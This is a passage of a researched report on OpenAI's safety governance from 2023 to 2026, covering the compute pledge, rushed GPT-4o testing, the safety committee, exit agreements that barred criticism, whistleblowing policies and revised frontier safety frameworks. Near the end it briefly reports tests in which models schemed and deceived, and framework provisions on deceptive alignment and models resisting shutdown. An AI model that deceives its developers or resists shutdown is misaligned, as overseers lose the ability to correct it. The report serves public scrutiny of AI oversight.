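| A fifth of the 2023 supply in every year | 20 | 20 | 5% |
| A fifth of all compute, as many people understood it | 20 | 80 | 20% |

By year four, the last reading implies sixteen times as much computing power as the first, and the published wording supports it least. Saying flatly that OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to safety overstates the pledge. But OpenAI did little to correct that impression, which probably helped with recruitment. Leike later called the team "a pretty effective retention tool".

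He was speaking to *The New Yorker*, whose April 2026 investigation cited four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. They said the team received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* (2026). One researcher added that most of that compute was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. OpenAI disputed the researchers' belief that it was saving better hardware for work that made money.

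In the example, spreading the promised compute evenly gives the team 5 units a year, which is 2% of OpenAI's supply once that supply reaches 250 units and 1% once it reaches 500. If the team received 1% to 2%, it got less than an even spread required, unless OpenAI's compute grew between two and a half and five times during the roughly ten months the team existed. OpenAI could still reply that it meant to deliver most of the compute later. The four years run until July 2027, so it has not yet missed the deadline.

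That defence is hard to reconcile with another detail in *The New Yorker*. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she did say so, a manager responsible for allocating the compute was not planning to deliver a large amount of it in the fourth year.

The sources also disagreed about when the team's chip shortage started. Five told Kahn it worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another said the shortage had existed from the beginning, in which case the board crisis cannot be the main explanation.

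After five senators asked OpenAI about the pledge, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told them on 31 July 2024 that the pledge was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". Altman wrote publicly the next day that OpenAI was committed to giving at least a fifth of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", and that it had said so in July 2023.

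The 2023 announcement called the Superalignment team OpenAI's main bet but expected "many teams" to contribute, which supports the claim that the compute was not for that team alone. However, it dedicated the compute to superintelligence alignment rather than to safety in general, and described work on ChatGPT's safety, misuse and bias as additional. Under Altman's wording, compute used to train ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests could count towards the 20%. OpenAI would do that work anyway, so his wording made the pledge much easier to keep.

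Altman also dropped the words "secured to date". Taken literally, his version promised a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, while Kwon's letter kept the limit. Neither man said how much compute safety research had used, and without that figure nobody outside the company can check any version of the pledge.

### One week to test GPT-4o

In July 2024 *The Washington Post* published the kind of example Leike had left out. Three people told the newspaper that some safety staff had felt pressure to rush their tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. The model was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before testing began, and the testers compressed the evaluations into a single week.

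A representative of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, said that a week had been enough to complete the tests. He said that in April he and company leaders, including Murati, had agreed to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the results were alarming. He added that the team had rehearsed the process for weeks and had human evaluators standing by in several cities.

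The fallback was sensible because, with it in place, a bad result would not force OpenAI to choose between cancelling the launch and ignoring the test. But the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have limited time to review the results, so even if the testers finished everything, the reviewers had to rush. The representative more or less conceded this, saying that the timing was "squeezed" and that the team had afterwards told itself not to do it again.

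The staff who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass, but they objected to the precedent. The story contains no evidence that the model was dangerous. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, made a similar point when she testified in Musk's lawsuit in 2026. She said the model in the case she described had not been a huge risk, but OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she also gave her "speculative opinion" that the company's approach to safety was better than xAI's, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

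Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but recognised that the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had run extensive internal and external tests to comply with the White House commitments, which set no minimum time for testing. She also said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future, a more specific concession than Leike had received. She gave no number of days, so almost any later schedule could meet that commitment.

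### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, eleven days after Leike's posts. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five senior employees also joined, including Schulman and Aleksander Mądry, and the company planned to consult outside experts. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and could only make recommendations to the full board.

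OpenAI did not mention Leike. It wrote that it had recently begun training its next frontier model and welcomed "a robust debate at this important moment". The timing suggests that the resignations at least hurried the decision to form the committee. The committee's membership was an obvious weakness, because Altman was helping to oversee his own management. Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* (2024) noted that his place on it had prompted concerns about self-policing.

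On 16 September OpenAI published the results of the review and changed the committee's membership. TIME reported that Altman, Taylor and the employees had left the committee. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who had joined the board in August, became chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, along with Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the company's leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests of major models. The committee would oversee launches "along with the full board" and could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

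The Preparedness Framework already allowed directors to stop a release, but a smaller committee without the chief executive now had the job of using that power. Altman still sat on the full board, which shared the oversight, and three of the committee's four members had served with him on its earlier version. Because the committee is made up of OpenAI's own directors, it does not meet the objection that former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had raised in *The Economist* that May, that self-regulation would prove "unenforceable" without outside oversight, however good anyone's intentions.

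It does answer the narrower criticism about Altman's membership, and outsiders could confirm the change. Critics had named a specific fault and OpenAI corrected it within four months, which is fairly good evidence that the criticism mattered.

For more than a year afterwards, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the committee had ever delayed anything. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could request delays until the company had taken certain precautions. In the same interview, which SecurityWeek carried, he declined to say whether it had done so, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. He said its concerns went beyond catastrophe to "the entire swath of safety and security issues" (Fortune, 2025), which could include a chatbot that harmed its users' mental health.

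Testifying in Musk's lawsuit in 2026, Kolter said there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also held models back on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. He reported no resistance from the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's later restructuring, found this encouraging but noted that Kolter had not said publicly when or why the committee intervened.

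The committee's chair has said under oath that it has used its power. Without the names of the models, readers cannot tell whether it overruled the company on something important or only asked for a short delay. Not every later delay should be credited to the committee. When OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it cited concerns that its own researchers had raised, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The committee remained in place after the 2025 restructuring, with authority to require safety measures or stop a release.

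### Twelve questions from the Senate

On 22 July 2024, Senators Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King sent Altman the letter that prompted him to restate the compute pledge. They asked twelve questions and wanted answers by 13 August (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). The seventh question, on whether independent experts could test OpenAI's systems before release, cites the *Washington Post* story about the rushed tests, though none of the questions names GPT-4o.

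Kwon replied on 31 July, almost two weeks early. The table below lists each question with his answer, as NDTV (2024) and other published accounts described it. Those accounts did not go through his letter point by point, so "None reported" does not necessarily mean that he left a question unanswered.

| | What the senators asked | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Will it honour the 20% compute pledge, and how? | Yes, on the wider definition |
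| 2 | Will it stop enforcing permanent agreements not to criticise the company? | Yes, except where the agreement binds both sides |
| 3 | Will it remove other terms that could punish critics, such as barring them from share sales? | Not answered; OpenAI repeated that it would not cancel vested equity |
| 4 | Can staff raise safety and cybersecurity concerns, and have any raised concerns about cybersecurity? | Yes to the first part; the second not answered |
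| 5 | How does it protect its models and research from theft? | None reported |
| 6 | Does it follow the rules against retaliation that it sets for suppliers? | Partly; OpenAI said staff had ways to raise concerns |
| 7 | Can independent experts test its systems before release? | None reported |
| 8 | Will independent experts take part in testing and governance? | Partly; Kwon pointed to the new safety committee |
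| 9 | Will it let US agencies test its next foundation model before release? | Not in the letter; Altman addressed it the next day |
| 10 | How does it monitor released models, and what misuse has it found? | None reported |
| 11 | Will it publish assessments of the effects of models already in use? | None reported |
| 12 | How will it meet the White House commitments? | None reported |

Kwon answered yes to two questions. Both concerned promises that OpenAI had already made in public, so agreeing committed it to little that was new. His silence on the third question is more revealing. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, and former employees could sell them only at events that the company organised. Someone who kept their shares but was excluded from these events would be unable to sell them. The senators evidently foresaw this, because they gave such sales as their example,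 but Kwon addressed only cancellation.

Altman addressed the ninth question in his 1 August post, saying that OpenAI had been working with the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that tests AI systems, on an agreement to give the institute early access to its next foundation model. VentureBeat connected the announcement with the senators' letter. But the letter was only ten days old and Altman described talks already under way, so the senators probably influenced when he announced the plan more than whether OpenAI had one.

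He gave no date, but OpenAI kept this promise better than the others. By mid-September it had reached agreements with the American and British institutes. It described them as collaboration on research into safety risks and standards, which sounds looser than access to an unreleased model. In December 2024 the two institutes themselves published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model that they had carried out before its full release, so outsiders could confirm the change in testing without relying on the company's word.

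### Later departures and the AGI Readiness team

The resignations continued through the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, estimated that OpenAI once had about 30 people working on the safety of AGI and that about 16 remained by late August. In an interview published in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he said he did not think the departures were coordinated and described them as "people sort of individually giving up". In the statement Goldman quoted, an OpenAI spokesperson did not dispute the numbers and replied that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

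Kokotajlo was by then estimating from outside OpenAI, and he acknowledged that he could not speak for everyone who had left. He said that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could pursue similar projects, and that others worked on the safety of current models. William Saunders, who had left the Superalignment team in February, told a Senate committee in September that he resigned because he had "lost faith" that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI by itself (Saunders, 2024).

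In October Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned after more than six years, and the company disbanded the AGI Readiness team. Brundage used "readiness" to mean being prepared to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable systems safely. OpenAI had closed two teams that worked on long-term safety within six months.

It is harder to establish who took over their work. When *The New Yorker* asked in 2026 to interview researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing," Tech Brew reported. One representative's remark is weak evidence of what OpenAI's researchers work on. The company still published safety evaluations, and in February 2026 it hired a new head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic. But when TechCrunch asked that spring how OpenAI was approaching the alignment of AGI, the company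 declined to comment.

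## 2024: agreements that barred former staff from criticism

When Jan Leike explained his resignation from OpenAI on 17 May 2024, most of the others who had left were saying very little. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), published by the news site Vox the same day, gave a reason for their silence. It reported that OpenAI had departing staff sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the share in the company's value they had already earned. This equity was often worth millions of dollars.

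### How the exit terms worked

OpenAI's employees held units in a holding company, Aestas Management Company. Under the contracts that granted the units, anyone who left had to sign a release of claims within 60 days or lose the units they had earned. OpenAI supplied the release only when the person left. A release of claims is usually a promise not to sue over past events, so a new employee who read the contract carefully might have expected only that.

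The exit papers that OpenAI (2024) gave departing staff went much further. Employees who signed gave up nearly every legal claim against the company, including whistleblowing claims, and agreed not to make "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. The promise had no end date, and because the clause lists disparaging statements separately from defamatory ones, it could have covered true criticism. In return, employees kept the units they had already earned and received nothing else.

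A separate clause required the employee to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except close family and professional advisers. A former researcher who declined to comment on OpenAI therefore couldn't explain that they had promised not to. Anyone who broke either promise owed OpenAI damages, with no stated limit, and OpenAI could take back the equity. The release let people obey court orders and give information to government agencies, but had no general exception for warning the public about a safety risk.

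Short deadlines added to the pressure to sign. OpenAI's exit letter allowed 60 days, but in two cases described in Piper's second report for Vox, on 22 May, the paperwork expired after seven. OpenAI refused one employee's request for an extra week. It warned another, who had asked for two weeks, that not signing "could impact your equity", and added that the company was "just doing things by the book".

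OpenAI also controlled its tender offers, the company-run sales in which staff could sell their equity. After one departing employee consulted a lawyer and declined to sign the agreement, OpenAI stopped saying it could cancel his equity and wrote that he could not take part in any future tender offer unless he signed. The holding company's founding documents gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could sell in a tender offer, and let it reduce the vested units of anyone it dismissed to zero.

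Most people signed, but Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who left in April, did not, and believed he had given up a very large sum. An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". One former employee who signed wrote later that they had received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. But few people would want to test that in a dispute with OpenAI with millions of dollars at stake.

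### From the first report to the release

OpenAI did not answer Vox before the first report appeared, but a spokesperson later told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company said this was a change of policy. When Piper asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." Even if the statement was accurate, OpenAI's exit letters had told people something different about what would happen if they declined to sign.

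Altman apologised on 18 May. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" and that the exit documents should never have contained a provision about cancelling it. He said he was embarrassed and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He also said OpenAI was already changing the wording. Vox reported criticism that the post did too little for people who had already left.

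The following Wednesday, Altman took questions from staff alongside Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Vox published its second report that day, including documents that all three men had signed. By evening OpenAI had issued a fuller statement, saying it was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now".

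On Thursday 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company told them, whether or not they had signed the agreement, that it had not cancelled their vested units and never would. By that account, Kokotajlo had kept his units. OpenAI also said it was removing the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and releasing former staff from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

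Criticism almost certainly led OpenAI to release former staff from the agreements. Kwon told staff in a leaked message that his team had noticed the equity provision about a month earlier, so OpenAI may already have been redrafting its forms for future departures. But it did not notify the people who had signed the old ones until six days after the first Vox report and one day after the second.

### What Altman knew

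Altman had denied knowing that OpenAI's documents threatened people's equity. The holding company's founding documents, which he signed on 10 April 2023, contain that threat, including the 60-day rule. All three signatures on the page are his. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got there without his knowledge, and OpenAI did not answer directly.

The signatures prove that Altman approved the document, but not that he read it. Chief executives sign many long legal documents that other people drafted. He might have seen the words "general release" and assumed they meant an ordinary promise not to sue. The nondisparagement clause was in the separate release, which Lightcap signed, so Altman's signature is poor evidence that he knew about that clause. It is better evidence that he knew about the equity threat, a term he had at least formally agreed to and later said he had not known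 about.

Kwon is in a more awkward position because he signed the exit letter as general counsel, and the letter, little more than a page long, states the 60-day rule in one plain sentence. He told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the delay in catching it "is on me". He accepted responsibility, but that doesn't explain how he could have missed a rule in a letter he signed.

The question came up again in April 2025, when twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, as Fortune (2025) reported. One of them, Todor Markov, said in a declaration that Altman had denied knowledge of the clause at a staff meeting. According to Futurism, Markov concluded from the Vox documents that Altman was "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees". Markov is a good witness to what Altman told the staff, but he was relying on the same signatures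 as everyone else when he concluded that Altman had lied. The judge declined to accept the brief because its factual assertions did not help with the legal questions then before the court.

### Who became free to speak

Outsiders could confirm that OpenAI sent the releases, because recipients published them. Andrew Carr, who had left in 2021, posted the full memo with the comment "I guess that settles that", according to BW People's *OpenAI Ends Non-Disparagement Clause For Employees*. Piper later wrote that about half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the release had since told her that OpenAI had released them, and that others had confirmed it too. She added that people who had signed before 2019 did not reliably get an email but could get a release by asking.

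Volunteers who compiled a list of former staff estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, but at first they found only five who had publicly said they had been released from the ban on criticism. Most of the others had probably been released too and saw no reason to announce it, though some may have been unsure whether they could. One recipient noticed that the email lifted the ban but not the duty to keep the agreement secret, so he asked for and received OpenAI's permission to mention it.

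Some of the emails said OpenAI was releasing the recipient from particular clauses, while others said that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is a weaker promise. A former employee working at METR pointed out that the original contract could be changed only in writing signed by both sides. It would still be hard for OpenAI to sue someone after telling them in writing that it would not.

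The exception for mutual agreements mattered more, because senior people are better placed to negotiate them and tend to know more. A nondisparagement clause is mutual when the company also promises not to disparage the employee. Piper wrote that the exception covered Ilya Sutskever, and probably the OpenAI leaders who had left to found Anthropic. OpenAI could have released those people from their promises while keeping its own, though it could fairly say that it had no right to cancel on its own a contract that also protected someone else. Sutskever gave his account in court in 2026.

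OpenAI took longer to give up its control over share sales. In its second report, Vox had urged the company to promise that it would not exclude anyone from sales for refusing to sign or for criticising it. OpenAI answered only that former employees had "been eligible to sell at the same price regardless of where they work". The main problem was how much former employees could sell and when, rather than the price. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported that in at least two earlier tender offers, current employees could sell up to $10 million of equity and former ones only $2 million. CNBC (2024) also found that former staff typically sold months later.

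In June OpenAI told shareholders that everyone would have the same sales limit and that it would no longer exclude former staff who worked for competitors. The second change is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI had told Vox a month earlier. OpenAI also said it would not enforce a clause that let it force people to sell back their units at fair market value. It had therefore fixed part of the problem by the time five senators asked about share sales in July. According to CNBC, though, the new rules did not include the specific promise that Vox had called for.

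SoftBank's offer that December to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI shares tested the new rules. Goldman (2024) reported in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* that current and former staff could each sell up to $10 million, but current staff would come first if too many people wanted to sell. OpenAI guaranteed current employees the full amount and former employees at least $2 million. About $2 billion of shares were eligible, so if everyone had tried to sell the maximum, some former employees would have been limited to roughly the same amount as under the old rules.

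### Anthropic's severance terms

Anthropic had also used nondisparagement terms, which came to light in mid-2024 when critics raised the matter on an online forum. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied there that Anthropic had never tied such terms to vested equity but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that this conflicted with the company's mission and that Anthropic had been removing the terms since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed them could say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

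McCandlish regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. A critic replied that this was false because at least one agreement had plainly forbidden signers to mention it. A former employee then confirmed that their agreement had been "very explicit" that they could not discuss its existence or terms.

In a further reply, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential nondisparagement agreement. He said the important point was that everyone was now free to talk about having signed one. He added that Anthropic would keep honouring its obligations under mutual agreements, so it kept an exception much like OpenAI's. The critic asked him to say outright that some staff had signed confidential agreements, which his answer had only implied. On the evidence, "unclear" was the wrong description of at least one contract.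 McCandlish may not have known its terms, as the former employee thought possible.

Anthropic's terms did less harm than OpenAI's. A severance payment is extra money, often a few weeks' or months' salary, and someone who turns it down keeps everything they have earned. Companies usually offer it only to people they dismiss or lay off, and one person who left Anthropic in 2023 said he had not received such an agreement. A startup founder in the same discussion found both clauses in the templates his lawyers and investors used. But in both cases, outsiders could not tell which former employees had promised to keep quiet, because the agreements were secret.

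Anthropic started removing the terms nine days after OpenAI's memo, which suggests that OpenAI's scandal prompted it to act. It announced the change only when critics asked, and one of them complained that it should have spoken up in May. The former employee who had contradicted McCandlish confirmed part of the change, reporting that Anthropic had since released them from the whole agreement, not only for safety concerns.

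### A right to warn

On 4 June thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They argued that staff were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help much because it protects reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks were not yet illegal. They asked companies to accept four principles:

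1. No agreements against criticism over risks, and no retaliation through people's vested pay.
2. A verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. A culture in which staff can also raise concerns in public, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

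The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept. An employee who is wrong about a danger, or careless about the details, could reveal something useful to a rival or an attacker. The signatories tried to meet this objection by agreeing that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first. Until then, they wanted staff to be free to go public.

In a reply quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", but it did not accept or reject any of the four principles. Platformer was also unimpressed with the signatories, who gave few details. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the press was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality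 agreements might explain the lack of detail. That is plausible, and it makes the letter hard to judge, because signatories who are not allowed to describe a danger can't show that it is real.

### The complaint to the SEC and the letters from Congress

In July, whistleblowers filed a formal complaint asking the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to investigate OpenAI's agreements (press release, Luskin 2024). According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they said the contracts could penalise staff for raising concerns with federal regulators and made them waive their right to whistleblower compensation.

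The leaked exit release only partly supports the complaint. It expressly let former employees give information to any state or federal agency, so it did not forbid them to contact the SEC. But they had to waive any money they might recover if an agency pursued claims on their behalf. Lawyers could argue over whether this waiver covered the rewards the SEC pays for useful tips, and an employee without a lawyer might well have assumed it did. The complaint also concerned OpenAI's employment and nondisclosure agreements, which may have been stricter. The SEC does not appear to have announced any outcome.

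Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican, took up the complaint on 1 August, a week and a half after five other senators had questioned OpenAI about its treatment of critics. Grassley (2024) asked whether the company had removed the restrictive terms and requested copies of the new agreements if it had. He also asked how many employees had sought to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had let them. His staff had already requested records twice. The copies would have been the simplest proof that the contracts had changed, but no reply from OpenAI seems to have become public.

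A week later Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Democrats, asked Altman how OpenAI protected whistleblowers and guarded against conflicts of interest. They wanted to judge whether "federal intervention may be necessary", according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024). They also repeated the Bing allegation in more detail, writing that Microsoft had tested an unreleased GPT-4 in India in 2022 before OpenAI's safety board approved it.

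### Whistleblowing policies at the five companies

In October 2024 OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) told employees they could go to a manager, human resources, the legal team or an anonymous Integrity Line. OpenAI (2026) dates that line to April 2024, before the Vox reports and the Right to Warn letter, so neither prompted its creation. They more likely prompted the decision to publish the policy, since OpenAI had faced by far the most criticism over silencing staff and none of the other four companies published its policy that year.

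In January 2026 OpenAI replaced the three-page policy with a thirteen-page version that treats AI safety concerns as a separate category, including any failure to follow the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2026). Staff may report to outside authorities without telling the company first. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and give an update within 30 days.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, had sent OpenAI a critique of its old Raising Concerns Policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new policy wholly or partly met eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations, and called it the most comprehensive at any frontier developer. OpenAI said the revision was already under way when the critique arrived. The new policy also refers to a new California law on frontier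 AI, which is another likely reason for the revision.

OpenAI still falls short of what the Right to Warn signatories wanted. Its own Compliance team runs the anonymous line, and an employee who disagrees with the outcome has no stated right of appeal. A safety concern leads to a review, which under the policy is not a formal investigation. Compliance checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and may pass the matter to senior leaders or the board's safety committee. This is a sensible way to handle honest disagreements about risk, but it is less reassuring to an employee who thinks the senior leaders are the problem.

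The policy also lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information, including leaks to the media, as misconduct. An appendix for the European Union says the law there may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public. Except where the law protects such disclosure, OpenAI has in effect refused the fourth principle.

The other companies have published less. In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025) launched a campaign for developers to release their whistleblowing policies, and named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among those that had not. xAI had told the Future of Life Institute that it had a policy but kept it private because it "only applies to xAI employees" (*Survey Responses*, 2025). This is a weak reason, because any company's policy is mainly for its employees, and job applicants might want to read it before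 they join. In the institute's November survey, *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI and Anthropic both still reported that their policies were not public.

Anthropic had disclosed more than xAI. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) noted that Anthropic's website described three channels for reporting safety concerns, and that the company had given the survey more details about confidentiality and protection from retaliation. By January 2026, Anthropic had also published its policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

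In mid-2024, during the argument over severance terms, Anthropic staff said that reports made through that channel went by default to the responsible scaling officer, who was McCandlish himself. An employee who didn't trust him could go to the board, where the contact was Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the sister of its chief executive. A commenter asked what someone with a complaint about the chief executive should do, and an Anthropic employee agreed to suggest adding another director.

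Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published their whistleblowing policies as of January 2026, according to AIWI. Their staff may be well protected, but AIWI thought these companies' systems were unlikely to be stronger than OpenAI's.

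## Safety frameworks rewritten, 2024–2026

Employees can report a breach of their company's safety framework only if they know what it requires, and those requirements kept changing between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in late 2023. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, and Meta and xAI in February 2025, the Seoul signatories' deadline for having a framework. By July 2026 all five companies had revised or replaced their frameworks at least once, and Anthropic was on its ninth version.

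Some revisions were sensible repairs. Companies found by running the tests that some of their first rules were unclear or too rigid, and occasionally they fixed a fault that a critic had pointed out. Most of the arguments were about companies loosening a promise before they had to keep it. Companies tend to describe both kinds of change as learning from experience, so the wording and date of a revision are better evidence of which kind it was than the announcement.

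| Framework | What triggers safeguards | What must follow, and whether work stops | Who decides | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2 (May 2025) | A model reaches a threshold for weapons or automated AI research, or Anthropic can't rule this out | Stronger safeguards; if these and interim measures fail, Anthropic withdraws the model or deletes its weights, and pauses training of equally capable ones | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer, who inform the board and the trust | Summaries of its reports on capabilities and safeguards |
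| Anthropic 3.0 (February 2026) | Similar thresholds, tied partly to recommendations for the whole industry | Anthropic must delay only in certain competitive situations | The same two people; sometimes the board and trust must approve | A risk report every three to six months, and a list of safety goals |
| OpenAI 2 (April 2025) | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | OpenAI's leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | Reports on capabilities and safeguards |
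| Google DeepMind 3.0 (September 2025) | "Critical capability levels" in weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research | No general release until internal reviewers accept the safety case | Google's own governance bodies | Test results in model cards and related reports |
| Meta 1.1 (2025) | A model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | No release at high risk; development stops at critical risk | Senior managers | A safety report for its flagship model, from 2026 |
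| xAI (August 2025) | Scores on chosen benchmarks | Conditions on release, but none for halting development | Staff whom xAI makes responsible for particular risks | Model cards, from August 2025 |

In every case, people inside the company decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so how strict the threshold is in practice depends on the tests used and on the managers who read the results.

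### Rules that changed after testing

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the policy's first big revision, took effect on 15 October 2024. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic described a "more flexible and nuanced approach" and kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic had also checked how well it followed the first version, and it admitted four lapses in its online change log (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished its latest round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. In one subject, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy required, which was meant to identify a model well before it became dangerous. It had also changed a test of autonomy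 without updating the policy. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had posed more than minimal risk.

Version 2.0 solved the first problem by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, and the third by dropping the sixfold margin. Anthropic's reasons are plausible. It wrote that the short interval had forced teams to keep running tests when they could have been improving them, and that nobody could yet predict a model's progress precisely enough to calculate a margin. Anthropic also deserves some credit for disclosing a three-day delay. Still, in both cases it had failed to meet a rule and then relaxed it, and outsiders have only its word that the stricter rule was unworkable.

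The 2023 policy put a model at AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) if it showed early signs that it could act autonomously. Version 2.0 also changed this, making autonomy a checkpoint. A model that could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours would prompt further testing, but not automatically stronger safeguards. Anthropic said it no longer thought such abilities called for ASL-3. It added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research.

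One part of the revision made the policy stricter. Anthropic would have to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold, rather than rely on a fixed list of tests. If it could not make that case, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. This rule is a good explanation for an operational change in May 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections although it said it was not sure the model needed them. The protections included classifiers, separate programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons.

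Google DeepMind mostly added risks to its framework. Version 1.0, dated 17 May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research (AGORA, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, 2024). Version 2.0, dated 4 February 2025, added ways to detect deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims (AGORA, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, 2025). Version 3.0, of 22 September 2025, also addressed models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down (Google DeepMind, 2025).

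Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) linked that last change to recent tests in which some models had schemed and deceived. So the revision probably followed new evidence about models, though outsiders had warned about loss of control for years. Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. It was the only version issued without a press release, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

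### Persuasion leaves one framework and enters another

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, replaced the four risk scores with two thresholds, High and Critical. It reduced the tracked categories from four to three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It no longer tracked persuasion, which had been a category in the 2023 version.

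Under the 2023 version, OpenAI could not release a model that still scored high for persuasion after safeguards. A high score meant roughly that the model could produce material as persuasive as the work of someone able to change opinion across a whole country. OpenAI later said it would instead deal with persuasion through other rules, including restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and by investigating misuse. Fortune (2025) described the change as turning a mandatory test into a voluntary consideration.

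There is a decent case for treating persuasion differently from biology. The ability to help an amateur make a pathogen has few good uses, but a persuasive model may do people some good. Fortune cited research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. A limit on persuasiveness is also hard to define, whereas testers can at least check whether a model's laboratory instructions would work.

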